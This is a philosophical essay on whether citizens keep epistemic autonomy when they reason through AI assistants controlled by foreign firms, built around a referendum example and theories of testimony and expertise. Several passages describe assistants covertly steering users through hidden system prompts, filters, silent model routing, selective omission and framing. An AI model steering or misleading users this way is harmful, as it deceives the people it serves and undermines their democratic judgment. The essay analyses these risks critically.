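# Epistemic autonomy when citizens reason through AI assistants controlled by foreign firms

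## Assistants, their controllers and the idea of epistemic autonomy

An AI assistant is a conversational computer system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, that answers questions and helps people reason. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned the patterns of human writing from an enormous body of text and generates new text in reply to a user's messages. People ask these systems about recipes and spreadsheets, but also about taxes, wars and elections.

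An assistant's *controller* is whoever can decide and change what it says, meaning the company that makes it and any state able to direct that company. An assistant is *foreign-controlled* for a user if the voters, courts and regulators of her own country cannot effectively hold its controller to account. An American assistant is therefore foreign in Lisbon or Nairobi, and a Chinese one is foreign in Texas.

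Whether any of this harms people's thinking is a question about *epistemic autonomy*, which is roughly governing one's own beliefs. Relying on an outside source does not by itself reduce it. Everyone gets most of what they know from other people, and a patient who trusts a good doctor still governs her own beliefs. It is hard to say when dependence becomes *erosion*, an actual loss of epistemic autonomy.

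Suppose Ana's country will hold a referendum on a treaty with the country where the firm behind her AI assistant has its headquarters. The treaty is long and Ana is not a lawyer, so she asks the assistant to summarise it, to list the arguments on each side and, once she has begun to lean one way, to test her reasoning. From the summary she learns by being told, which philosophers call testimony. She weighs the listed arguments herself, though she did not choose them. When the assistant tests her reasoning, it takes part in the thinking. The firm's government has a stake in the result, and the firm may have one too. Between them they can change the answers Ana gets, though the example does not assume that the firm wants to sway her vote.

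### How values get into an assistant

Values enter an assistant by four routes. The first is the training text. The model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of web pages, books and other writing, and so reproduces whatever is common there. If the collection holds ten articles in favour of trade treaties for every one against, or very little in Ana's language, the model's writing will tend to reflect that, whether or not the firm intended it. The firm chooses the collection, but changing it means training a new model more or less from the start, which takes months.

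After its initial training, a model will continue any text, so the firm trains it again on conversations and rewards the kinds of answers it wants. OpenAI and Anthropic guide this stage with long published descriptions of good conduct, which OpenAI calls its Model Spec and Anthropic calls its constitution. Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that the document is crucial to training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but warns that the behaviour may fall short of it.

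OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why a model may not behave as its specification describes. Staff usually write the Spec up to three months ahead of the models' actual behaviour. Training sometimes has unintended effects, and it cannot cover every situation that users will bring. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in new situations. A published specification is therefore good evidence of what a controller wants people to think it intends, decent evidence of what it does intend, and weaker evidence of what Ana will read on her screen.

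Hidden instructions change what goes into the model without changing the model itself. The firm can place a system prompt, a block of text that Ana never sees, before her first question. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks the instructions a model may receive, with higher ones overriding lower ones when they conflict: fixed rules in the Spec itself, the firm's own system messages, the app developer's instructions, and finally the user's requests. OpenAI also noted that developers may not know that a system message exists, and that users typically see little beyond their own messages and the replies.

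One example in that edition shows how much this allows. A developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the reply OpenAI marks as correct is a plain "No" with a supporting argument. OpenAI adds that the user may not know the developer has turned off the usual neutrality. Its usage policies forbid some kinds of deception, and it may act against a developer's account. If Ana used a free referendum app that somebody had built on the same model instead of ChatGPT, she could be reading one campaign's arguments, and nothing in the text would show it.

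Filters are separate programs around the model that inspect questions or answers and then block, replace or redirect them. OpenAI points out that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product, which also includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in October 2025 ChatGPT was routing conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a model that might differ from the one the user had chosen, and it would name the active model if the user asked. The purpose was humane, but the same mechanism could send every question about a treaty to a model with different training, and Ana would have to think to ask which model was answering.

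A controller can change an assistant's system prompt and filters overnight. An engineer edits a text or a rule, and the change applies to every conversation from then on. On 22 January 2026, for example, OpenAI updated the system prompt to make ChatGPT's default personality more conversational. Swapping one trained model for another is nearly as quick. In June 2025 the company withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because monitoring tools had detected a rise in flagged content. On 11 March 2026 it retired the GPT-5.1 models and automatically moved people's existing conversations to their successors. Some changes are accidental. In January 2026 OpenAI mistakenly reduced the amount of reasoning ChatGPT did under one setting, and it restored the previous level on 4 February.

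The training text is slow to change, and further training falls somewhere in between. The Spec is quick to edit, but an edit does little until further training reflects it. So the assistant Ana tested on Monday, with questions she knew the answers to, may differ from the one that summarises the treaty for her on Thursday.

### What the firms promise

OpenAI published its current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance now follows five values, one of which, human agency, directly concerns users' own thinking. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, adds that OpenAI undertakes to respect people's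 freedom to form their own views and keeps objectivity as a strong default. A user or developer can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what the user would like. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully comply.

The 2025 edition, now replaced, went into more detail about steering. OpenAI wrote there that "forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and personal identity", and instructed the assistant never to steer users towards an agenda of its own. Steering included manipulation, hiding relevant facts, selective emphasis, leaving out certain viewpoints, and refusing to discuss a controversial topic. For example, answering a question about Tiananmen Square by describing its architecture and festivals without mentioning 1989 counted as a violation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two editions line by line in *OpenAI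 Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them philosophically and practically similar, so the older wording is probably still a fair guide to the company's aims.

These are good promises, and Ana would have less to worry about if OpenAI kept them perfectly, but they have limits. The one that helps her most is OpenAI's promise, restated in March 2026, never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The 2025 edition encouraged outside developers to follow the same principles but did not require it. That edition also barred local versions of the product from overriding its main principles, except to comply with the law, and promised more openness where local laws led to significant changes. A state that can pass a law binding the firm can therefore use this openly stated exception to influence the assistant's answers. OpenAI can also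 easily revise its promises, and it updated the Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026.

Yuval Shany, a professor of international law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, makes a related complaint about Anthropic's constitution. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, he objects that the document gives little context on how it is used in training, and that its passage on the company's more specific guidelines is brief and abstract. He also thinks it avoids some hard questions, such as what happens if Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to building an epistemic ecosystem of trust. Ana's referendum could create that conflict whichever firm made her assistant.

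### What it takes to think for oneself

A company can promise to respect people's own thinking without saying what makes thinking someone's own. The oldest philosophical answer is that the thinker must rely on nobody else. Matheson and Lougheed recall in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on epistemic autonomy, that Descartes forbade inquirers to rely on the ideas of others and that Locke denied that other people's opinions give us knowledge, even when they are true. Elizabeth Fricker gave this ideal its sharpest form in 2006, describing an autonomous person who "takes no one else's word for anything" and accepts only what she has found out with her own faculties.

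Fricker described the ideal in order to reject it. Fricker wrote that any being like us who tried to live that way would be "either paranoid, or severely cognitively lacking, or deeply rationally incoherent". John Hardwig had made much the same point in 1985, arguing that pursuing autonomy on every question would leave a person with crude, untested and therefore irrational beliefs. In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) gives the example of Luna, who wants to know the molecular formula of caffeine and has a friend who is a chemist. Luna could try to work the formula out from measurements, but she would probably get it wrong, and her friend has just told her the answer.

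The ideal of self-reliance would require Ana to give up the assistant, along with the translation of the treaty, the economic forecasts, the newspapers, and what her sister, who works in customs, tells her. It also gives her no reason to prefer any of these to a propaganda leaflet, since relying on anyone else's word counts as the same kind of loss. Tanesini argues in *Intellectual Autonomy and Its Vices* that this is a defect in principle, because an account of autonomy has to separate good outside influences from bad ones, and the idea of self-reliance offers no way to do so. Reading OpenAI's promises as a guarantee of no influence has the same problem. A firm can refrain from trying to steer people, but any two-page summary of a long treaty will affect what they conclude, because somebody or something has to leave out most of the treaty.

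If all knowledge gained from others reduces autonomy, then everyone's autonomy is reduced, and we learn nothing specific about assistants. The question is therefore which kinds of dependence erode autonomy, and the field has largely come to accept this. J. Adam Carter, who has argued that knowledge requires autonomously formed belief, published a book with Neil Levy in October 2026 whose subtitle, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy* page, is *Epistemic Autonomy Beyond the Myth of Independence*.

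Sandy Goldberg's version (2013) is more usable than the hermit's. Goldberg's autonomous subject judges on the basis of reasons she possesses, appreciates why they matter, and could explain how they bear on the question if asked. Those reasons can come from someone else. Matheson rightly contrasts autonomous deliberation with mere deference, which means adopting a view solely because the source holds it. Autonomy requires thinking "for ourselves, not by ourselves", a phrase Matheson borrows from Nathan King, so others can even teach a person how to weigh reasons.

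Ana can do well by this standard. Her view is her own if she learns from the assistant that the treaty sends disputes to an arbitration panel, sees why that matters, and could explain it to a neighbour without her phone, but not if she can report only that the assistant favoured No.

How much of this Ana needs to do depends on the question. Matheson and Lougheed report that Joseph Shieber would limit Kant's advice to think for yourself to philosophical, moral and mathematical matters. Many philosophers accept taking an archaeologist's word for the age of a pot but see something wrong with taking anyone's word on a moral question. A referendum raises both kinds of question. What a given article obliges Ana's country to do is a matter for lawyers, and she may as well take the answer from a good source. But whether that obligation is worth what the country gets in return depends partly on what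 she cares about, and it would be odd to take that on someone else's word.

However, Goldberg's account covers the reasons Ana has and leaves out those she never received. This omission is a problem when someone controls the source. If the assistant's list omits the strongest argument against the treaty, Ana can possess, appreciate and articulate every reason on the list and still reach the conclusion that whoever shaped it wants her to reach.

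The omission need not be hostile. Philosophers use the term *epistemic paternalism* for withholding evidence from people to bring them closer to the truth. Judges do this when they exclude prejudicial evidence from a jury in the hope of a sounder verdict. A firm might keep a misleading argument about the treaty out of its assistant's answers for the same reason. Matheson and Lougheed count even the jury case as some loss of autonomy for the juror. Unlike Ana, though, the juror lives under rules that her own courts and legislature can change.

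Linda Zagzebski shifts the focus from the reasons to the person managing them. She describes intellectual autonomy as a right or ideal of self-direction in acquiring and keeping beliefs, which requires a proper degree of self-trust. The self-directed person reflects conscientiously on her beliefs and resolves the tensions she feels among them. Tanesini, drawing on Fricker, objects that someone could do this by bending her beliefs to fit her wishes, and end up with beliefs that are harmonious but false. A further difficulty arises when Ana asks the assistant to test her reasoning, because the assistant picks out the conflicts that she then reconciles.

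*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Sarah Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) divides self-governance into two conditions. *Competence* covers the mental capacities needed for sound decisions, such as memory, planning and self-control. *Authenticity* requires that the values driving a person are her own and not the product of illegitimate outside influence. The paper argues that both conditions are at risk when professionals such as doctors and judges use AI to support decisions, because skills fade with disuse and values can shift without the user noticing. Ana is not exercising a professional skill, so the worry about fading skills applies to her less clearly than the worry about values.

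Catherine Elgin also takes autonomy to be self-governance but gives it a social basis. In Elgin's view, people govern their beliefs by norms that they have justified to one another, so autonomy and interdependence support each other. This is a demanding test for a foreign-controlled assistant. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI instructed its models to give each side of a disputed question attention in proportion to its level of acceptance and its evidential support. But acceptance varies between populations, and a position that is mainstream in Ana's country may have hardly any adherents in the firm's. OpenAI collects public comments on the Spec and says it has made deliberate efforts to gather democratic input, but people inside the company approve the final text. Ana's compatriots can therefore comment on the norm but cannot vote on it.

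Tanesini's own proposal is that an autonomous believer is *answerable* for her beliefs, meaning that she can weigh the reasons for them and for the alternatives. This distinguishes two cases that look alike from outside. A follower indoctrinated by a guru may have plenty of arguments ready, but is not autonomous because he can no longer consider that the guru might be untrustworthy. Someone who believes something merely because another person said it can be fully autonomous, provided that she could consider reasons not to trust that person. Tanesini concludes that outside forces undermine autonomy only when they wear away the ability to consider alternatives. This test is plausible but lenient. Tanesini grants that an answerable person may judge very badly, and Ana could remain able to doubt her assistant without ever doing so.

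Robert Roberts and Jay Wood, by contrast, build quality into the definition. Their autonomous thinker is "properly regulated by others" and makes a reasonable, active use of guidance. King similarly places autonomy between servility, which outsources everything, and isolation, which ignores what others know. These views are hard to disagree with, but Roberts and Wood's definition depends on what counts as "properly". It leaves open whether guidance from a foreign firm qualifies when that firm's government has signed the treaty under discussion.

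C. A. J. Coady's account (2002) comes closer to the political side of the problem. Coady finds three elements in intellectual autonomy. *Independence* is freedom from interference and domination. Domination, roughly, means being subject to someone's unchecked power to interfere, even if they never use it. *Self-creation* is the freedom to shape one's own intellectual life by ordering one's priorities. *Integrity* is standing up for the truth. Independence is especially relevant here, because on this view Ana's autonomy could suffer even if every answer she got was accurate and fair. Self-creation is also relevant, because an assistant that ends its replies with suggestions influences what its user looks into next. In March 2026 OpenAI adjusted one of its models to cut down on teasing closing lines such as "You'll never believe". If every suggested follow-up about the treaty concerns tariffs,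 Ana may never ask about the courts.

Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, suggest that epistemic autonomy has several typical features, each of which comes in degrees, instead of choosing one of the many existing accounts. The features are figuring things out yourself, trusting others with good reason, forming beliefs in ways that do not bypass your own competences, and believing conscientiously. They compare two users of the writing assistant Grammarly, both named Agnes. The nine-year-old has minimal autonomy while the professional editor keeps a high degree of it, because of what each brings to the software. They also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which people keep up an illusion of competence while becoming dependent.

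The graded view suits Ana's case better than a pass-or-fail one. A treaty lawyer who asked for the same summary would catch a mistake that Ana might miss. Ana could score well on figuring things out, since she does a good deal of her own weighing, and poorly on trusting with good reason. She could also easily deceive herself, because an hour of lively argument with a fluent assistant feels a lot like having mastered the treaty. The tool stays fixed in the Agnes pair, but Ana's problem is partly about who can alter it, which matters most for whether she has good reason to trust it.

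Thomas Scanlon's 1972 article on freedom of expression had already explained what good reason requires. An autonomous person may rely on the judgment of others, Scanlon wrote, but she must be prepared to advance independent reasons for thinking that judgment likely to be correct, and to weigh it against contrary evidence. Unlike Goldberg's subject, she does not need to have the source's own reasons. Ana therefore does not need to master treaty law, but if her neighbour asks why she believes the assistant about the arbitration panel, she needs to give some reason beyond the fact that it sounded sure.

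The assistant's assurance that it has no bias is not independent evidence, because it is the assistant's own testimony. The firm's published specification is a little better, because outsiders can compare the product with it, but the controller wrote it. Checking a few points of the summary against the treaty itself would count as independent evidence, and so would tests by people with no tie to the firm. A personal track record counts too, but it is hard to build. Buijsman and colleagues point out that a damaged shovel looks damaged and that radiologists learn the known ways in which a scanner fails, whereas AI systems mostly give no warning when they go wrong. An assistant's bad answers tend to read as smoothly as its good ones. A track record also becomes outdated if the controller changes the system prompt after Ana has finished checking.

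Reliance on an assistant erodes a user's epistemic autonomy when she adopts its judgment and could not give any reason to think it likely to be correct, other than reasons that come from the assistant or its controller. How strong her independent reasons must be is debatable, since few patients could say much in defence of their trust in a doctor, but having none at all is a clearer case.

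## What the philosophy of testimony says about taking an assistant's word

Ana should have some reason to trust her assistant beyond its own assurances and those of the firm that makes it. Philosophers of testimony have long disagreed about how much reason a hearer needs, and some think she normally needs none. Nearly all of them had human speakers in mind, so their theories need some adjustment to apply to an assistant.

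### Relying on someone else's reasons

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, admits that he believes many things without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He thinks such beliefs can be rational, because a person can have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons. Suppose a treaty lawyer tells Ana that nobody can appeal against the arbitration panel's rulings. Ana has not studied the treaty, lacks the training to study it properly and might not follow the lawyer's explanation. She can still rationally believe the lawyer if she has good reason to think that the lawyer did the necessary work. If such beliefs were irrational, Hardwig argues, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each would hold more beliefs that they could not support alone.

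Ana's reasons here are about the lawyer, not the treaty. Hardwig denies that they are evidence for the claim itself, since the case for the claim gets no stronger when Ana learns that the lawyer has evidence. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi 2007) disputes that laypeople have no evidence in such cases. Hardwig's view can survive this objection, because Ana's reasons depend on the lawyer's whether or not we call them evidence. When people rely on one another in a chain, someone at the end of it must have examined the evidence directly.

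Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson can raise objections to an expert's view, he says, but she should let the expert judge them, because only the expert knows the subject well enough.

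The exceptions to the rule matter more for Ana than the rule itself. Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues or giving in to social pressure. Such charges matter less among specialists, who can test a biased colleague's arguments and will detect the bias. Ana cannot test the arguments, and she already has grounds to suspect an interest in the outcome because the firm's government wants the treaty.

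When Ana asks an assistant, it is also hard to say who, if anyone, checked the treaty. The assistant's sentence about appeals may derive from legal commentary in its training text, in which case she is relying on lawyers she cannot identify. Or the model may have produced the sentence by processing the treaty itself, in which case no person checked the treaty.

### Whether trust needs a reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* introduces the main dispute with an example in which someone tells you that your team won last night. If a friend who is a reliable sports reporter tells you, you are clearly justified in believing it. If a stranger tells you, it is less clear whether you are justified, even if you have no reason to doubt him.

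*Reductionists*, who trace their view to David Hume, say that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons cannot rest on more testimony. Justification by testimony then reduces to perception, memory and inference. Global reductionists require reasons to think that people's word is reliable in general, which no one can get. To check Alice's word I may need Bill's, and to check Bill's I may need Carly's. The global view also treats very different subjects alike. Your friends are nearly always right about which music they like, but much less often right about politics.

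Local reductionists require only that a listener have reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Critics reply that a three-year-old has no such reasons for believing her parents, though she surely learns from them. They add that a traveller in a new country seems justified in following a passer-by's directions to her hotel, although she knows nothing about him.

*Anti-reductionists* conclude that a hearer may believe what people say unless she has grounds for doubt. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century source of this view, thought that God or nature had disposed people to tell the truth, to believe each other, and to sense when someone is not to be trusted. The usual objection is that this view permits gullibility. In an example of Jennifer Lackey's, someone sees aliens drop a notebook and reads in it, in what appears to be English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends.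 She has no reason to doubt the report or to believe it, and it would be silly of her to accept it.

Hybrid theories make justification depend on both the speaker and the hearer. In Lackey's version, the speaker must be reliable, and the hearer needs only enough reason that trusting the speaker is not irrational. Whether Ana is justified would then depend partly on facts about the firm that she cannot see.

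Assistants are an awkward case for anti-reductionists, because Reid's default of trust rests on a natural human tendency to tell the truth. Any tendency an assistant has to give true answers comes from a firm's training, which the firm could change. An anti-reductionist could still defend trusting assistants by default, on the grounds that millions of people have found them useful. But that defence relies on evidence about how assistants and firms behave, so it comes close to conceding the reductionist's point that trust in testimony needs such evidence.

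### Listening for signs

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defends a local reductionism that requires less of hearers than its critics suppose. She argues that hearers can often confirm for themselves that a speaker is trustworthy, once it is clear what they need to confirm. She is responding to the argument that, because people learn from testimony but generally cannot confirm a speaker's trustworthiness, they must have a right to trust without confirming it. A speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement if she makes it sincerely and is competent on the matter, where competence means that if she sincerely asserted the statement, it would be true.

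Fricker wants hearers to *monitor* speakers, which means they would notice any signs of untrustworthiness and respond to them. Monitoring mostly happens below the level of conscious thought and does not require a thorough investigation of the speaker. A hearer who monitors may assume by default that a speaker is sincere. She may also assume he is competent on everyday matters, such as his name or what he had for breakfast. On subjects where people are often wrong, she needs to know something about this speaker's abilities.

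A speaker's track record helps, but Fricker thinks it is better to explain why the speaker made the claim. When a sober friend reports seeing flying saucers, we wonder whether she is joking, has been tricked, has lost her mind, or is right, and what we believe depends on which explanation seems best.

The main objection comes from psychology. In *In defence of gullibility*, Michaelian (2010) draws on lie detection research to argue that monitoring speakers for honesty is about as reliable as trusting them blindly, because people are poor at spotting liars. This seriously weakens Fricker's remark that insincerity usually shows in a speaker's manner, but it weakens the rest of her account less. A person who knows that a car dealer earns a commission can discount the sales talk without reading the dealer's face, and experiments in which strangers watch each other for signs of lying leave out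 most of that background knowledge.

### Monitoring an assistant

The way people talk is a rough clue to their competence. Someone who talks like a physicist has probably learned some physics, since people usually pick up the language of a subject along with its content. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that chatbots break this link. A model trained on expert writing can produce expert style whether or not the content is right, and how confident it sounds need not match how likely it is to be right. Ana can still reject an obviously absurd answer, but she isn't justified in accepting one just because it sounds like a treaty lawyer wrote it.

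Part of this argument is out of date. Magnus drew on the ChatGPT of 2023, which invented court cases for two lawyers and told one of them that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do. Assistants can now look things up and make far fewer mistakes, so Magnus's claim that a chatbot is not the kind of thing that could be an authority looks too strong. The point about style has held up better, and it may matter more as mistakes become rarer, because Ana has probably stopped checking for them after a hundred good answers.

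A citizen might test an assistant on what she already knows. Magnus calls this calibration and explains that it works for ordinary sources because it would be a coincidence if a source's reliability ended exactly where the user's knowledge did. Calibration can easily go wrong with a chatbot. Magnus found that ChatGPT described a well-known argument in the philosophy of science quite well but gave a flatly wrong account of a closely related thesis that only a handful of papers mention.

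The problem is worse when the firm controlling the assistant has a stake in the answer, because the failure would then be no coincidence. Ana's assistant may be excellent on recipes, tax forms and the history of her town because nobody at the firm cares what it tells her about them. If anyone tampered with it, they would tamper with its answers about the treaty. Fricker rightly defines trustworthiness statement by statement, and notes that a habitual liar can be sincere on a particular occasion. A usually honest source can likewise mislead on a particular occasion, so an honest record on a thousand other subjects is weak evidence about the one where somebody has a motive to deceive.

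Sincerity is even harder to monitor. A person is insincere when she says what she does not believe, and Magnus doubts that chatbots have beliefs in the usual sense. If Magnus is right, the assistant cannot be insincere, but the people who control it can. The firm's staff have no view about most of what the assistant tells people, so the question of sincerity does not arise for most of its answers. It does arise if someone at the firm, or an official who can give the firm orders, believes that the arbitration clause is bad for Ana's country and has the assistant play it down.

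Ana never meets that person. She cannot hear their voice or learn their reputation, and she may not know that anyone gave an instruction. The signs of one mostly lie outside her conversation, for instance in changes in what the assistant tells people from one month to the next, or in differences between its answers in two languages. Fricker also justifies presuming sincerity on the grounds that nearly all the statements people make that seem sincere are sincere. Whether the same is true of a firm's assistant on a subject the firm's government cares about is a separate factual question, and Ana cannot settle it by listening to the assistant.

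### Who answers to Ana

Some philosophers think that reductionists and anti-reductionists both overlook what a speaker does in telling someone something. On the *assurance view*, she vouches for its truth and invites the hearer to trust her, and that guarantee is part of what justifies the hearer in believing her. An article in The Conversation illustrates the difference between trust and mere reliance. If a friend promised to water your tulips while you were on holiday and carelessly let them die, you could feel betrayed, whereas you could only be disappointed if an automatic sprinkler failed.

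The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports a good objection. An eavesdropper who hears your friend tell you that the ice cream shop is open seems as justified in believing it as you are, though your friend assured her of nothing. The assurance may therefore add little to the hearer's justification, but it still determines whom the hearer may blame. This creates a problem with assistants. OpenAI has promised not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, and Ana could blame the company for breaking that promise. But the promise concerns how the company runs ChatGPT, and nobody at OpenAI has vouched for the sentence about appeals.

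The assistant itself can vouch for a claim only if its output counts as testimony. In everyday use, people behave as if it does. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that users argue with chatbots, get annoyed when the answers are evasive and cite them in discussions, and that firms build the systems to apologise and correct themselves. Researchers and careful professionals may treat the output as raw data to check, but Ana, reading a long treaty at home, probably does not.

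According to Freiman and Miller's *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), the standard view in epistemology is that only humans can testify. Sparrow and Flenady's *The Testimony Gap* (2025) gives what is probably the strongest argument for this view. They borrow the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no thought of leaving, has not really made the claim. Neither has a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things, however accurate it is, and Sparrow and Flenady think the same is true of AI systems. They argue that a machine cannot make commitments because nobody can hold it responsible, so it cannot testify, and its output is worthless as evidence unless a human vouches for it.

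"Worthless" goes too far, and Sparrow and Flenady allow that someone who has watched a machine for long enough can form beliefs from its output, as long as she takes responsibility for doing so. But a machine cannot answer for being wrong. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI assertion*. They argue that a speaker can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. A model trained to be correct may meet the first condition, but its users have no way to sanction it.

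The opposing argument is that an instrument is a poor model for Ana's assistant. She can ask the assistant why the rulings are final, get a reason in plain sentences, and object to it, none of which she can do with a thermometer. Freiman (2024) proposes the category of *AI-testimony* for output that makes claims, reaches the user with no other human directly involved, and seems to her like a person's. The category does not credit the machine with human-like agency. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find weighty arguments both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions, and settle on calling them "proto-assertors". *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) classifies the user's belief by whether she took the output at face value. Bell (2026) notes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that philosophers usually define testimony by communicative intentions that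 present AI systems probably lack, so the argument is partly about whether to change the definition.

Whether the assistant testifies or is an instrument affects where Ana directs a complaint. If it testifies, she will naturally complain to the assistant, which will apologise, with no consequences for anyone. If it is an instrument, she has to look for the people who vouch for it. Sometimes they are easy to identify. Butlin and Viebahn observe that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy, so a campaign that runs a referendum app is speaking through the model and is to blame for what it says, though Ana still has to find out who runs the app. In other cases, according to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, there may be nobody who can fairly be held accountable for what a chatbot said.

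Sparrow and Flenady think a community can accept this if it decides together who is qualified to vouch for a machine, and if the people who depend on the machine can assess its use. A community can meet these conditions for a hospital's diagnostic system when the hospital answers to the community's courts and medical boards. Ana's compatriots can form an opinion of a foreign firm, but they have few ways to make it reply. The instrument view is better for Ana because it directs her to the people who can change the answers and shows her how little she can ask of them.

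### Deferring on moral and political questions

So far Ana has asked about facts, but she also has to judge what the treaty is worth, and philosophers disagree about taking anyone's word on such questions. Hardwig limited his argument to questions on which there is evidence. In a separate article, he treated moral reasoning as a dialogue among presumed equals, in which nobody can settle a question as an expert.

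The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* call the two camps pessimists and optimists. Some pessimists hold that nobody can gain moral knowledge from testimony, and others that relying on it is somehow irrational. One argument for pessimism draws on a point Matheson and Lougheed make about deference in general, that a person can collect truths by believing whatever a reliable source tells her and still not understand how they fit together. If Ana votes No because a wise friend called the treaty unjust, she may be right, but she does not know what would have made it just and will need the friend again for the next treaty. Fricker's theory also supports pessimism, because its default of competence covers only questions on which people are nearly always right, and moral and political questions are not among them.

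Optimists reply that if testimony is acceptable on other subjects, it is acceptable on moral ones. Insisting on seeing for oneself can also do harm. Matheson and Lougheed mention people who refuse to believe reports of sexual harassment because their own experience was different. A man who has never faced a certain kind of remark may be right to take women's word that it is demeaning. A pessimist could say that he is learning facts about the remark from them and drawing the moral conclusion himself, but in practice it is hard to separate the two.

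Referendums strengthen the pessimists' case. A referendum counts citizens' judgments, and if half a million people adopt the same judgment from the same assistant, the result partly measures how many people use that assistant. The optimists' reply is weak here because it holds only where the source deserves trust on the question, and that is in doubt when the firm controlling the assistant has a stake in the result.

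Ana may ask the assistant to summarise the treaty without ever asking whether it is just. The summary opens with investment figures, describes the treaty as "modernising" trade, and mentions the arbitration panel only in its last paragraph, under "technical provisions". Even if every sentence were true, she would have absorbed a view of what matters most, while thinking that she had deferred to the assistant only on the facts and made the value judgments herself.

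Neither camp's argument covers framing of this kind, because both concern moral claims that a hearer knowingly accepts. Fricker's test doesn't cover it either, since sincerity and competence are properties of a speaker making an assertion, and putting paragraphs in a certain order is not an assertion. If Ana's neighbour, who exports olive oil, gave her the same summary, Ana would know why investment came first and allow for it. With the assistant, she would have to work out whether the order came from an instruction, the training text or chance. If it came from an instruction, somebody may have been insincere, and if it came from the training text, the assistant was less competent to summarise than it seemed, but the summary would look the same in either case.

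Fricker asks for a standing ability to notice signs of insincerity or incompetence. Having independent reasons, as Scanlon requires, does not guarantee this ability, because Ana's reasons could come from checks she made before the controller changed the instructions. It would be enough if the treaty's text, a newspaper that reports on the firm, or a neighbour with a different source would alert her when something was wrong. She would not need a talent for detecting lies, which Michaelian gives good grounds to doubt that anyone has. Reliance on an assistant erodes a user's epistemic autonomy when she has no such means of noticing that the assistant, or whoever is behind it, is insincere or incompetent, however attentive she is.

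## How a layperson can judge an expert source whose controller has interests

Ana seldom has only one source. If her assistant says that the treaty will lower food prices and an economist on the evening news says that it will raise them, she has to decide which to trust more, because she cannot do the economics herself. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson can ever make that choice on good grounds without becoming an expert. Goldman thinks that she may have good reasons to prefer one source, whereas Hardwig had called such trust blind.

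Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson could use to judge between two human experts: the arguments on each side, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and past track records. When a source's controller has a stake in the answer, that stake also weakens the other four kinds of evidence.

### Five kinds of evidence

Most of an expert's argument is *esoteric*, Goldman's word for claims that a layperson cannot check. Ana cannot tell whether the economist's model of grain imports is sound, but she can see how the economist and her opponent answer each other's objections. If the economist answers every objection and her opponent answers none, Ana can reasonably infer that the economist knows more. Goldman gives less weight to quick, smooth replies, because a coached witness can produce them too.

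An assistant always replies quickly and smoothly, so it will rarely lose an exchange in the way Goldman describes. Asking the assistant to present both sides is worse, because then its controller can also influence how good the economist's case sounds. Many assistants now display step-by-step reasoning before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that this display encourages people to see something human-like in the assistant, to rate the assistant's thinking above their own and to defer to it. Ana can better judge the assistant by its *exoteric* claims, the ones a layperson can check. For example, if it cites Article 14 for the notice period, she can read that article.

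She could also ask two more assistants and see whether they agree. Goldman warns that agreement does not always add evidence, since a thousand followers who believe whatever their guru believes are no better evidence than the guru alone.

Suppose three sources each get a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong together 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) and exactly two are wrong 9.6% of the time (3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8), so the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If all three take their answers from one origin, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is wrong 20% of the time. When all three agree, independent sources are wrong only about 1.5% of the time, while sources with a shared origin are still wrong 20% of the time. A layperson who sees only the three matching answers cannot tell which case applies.

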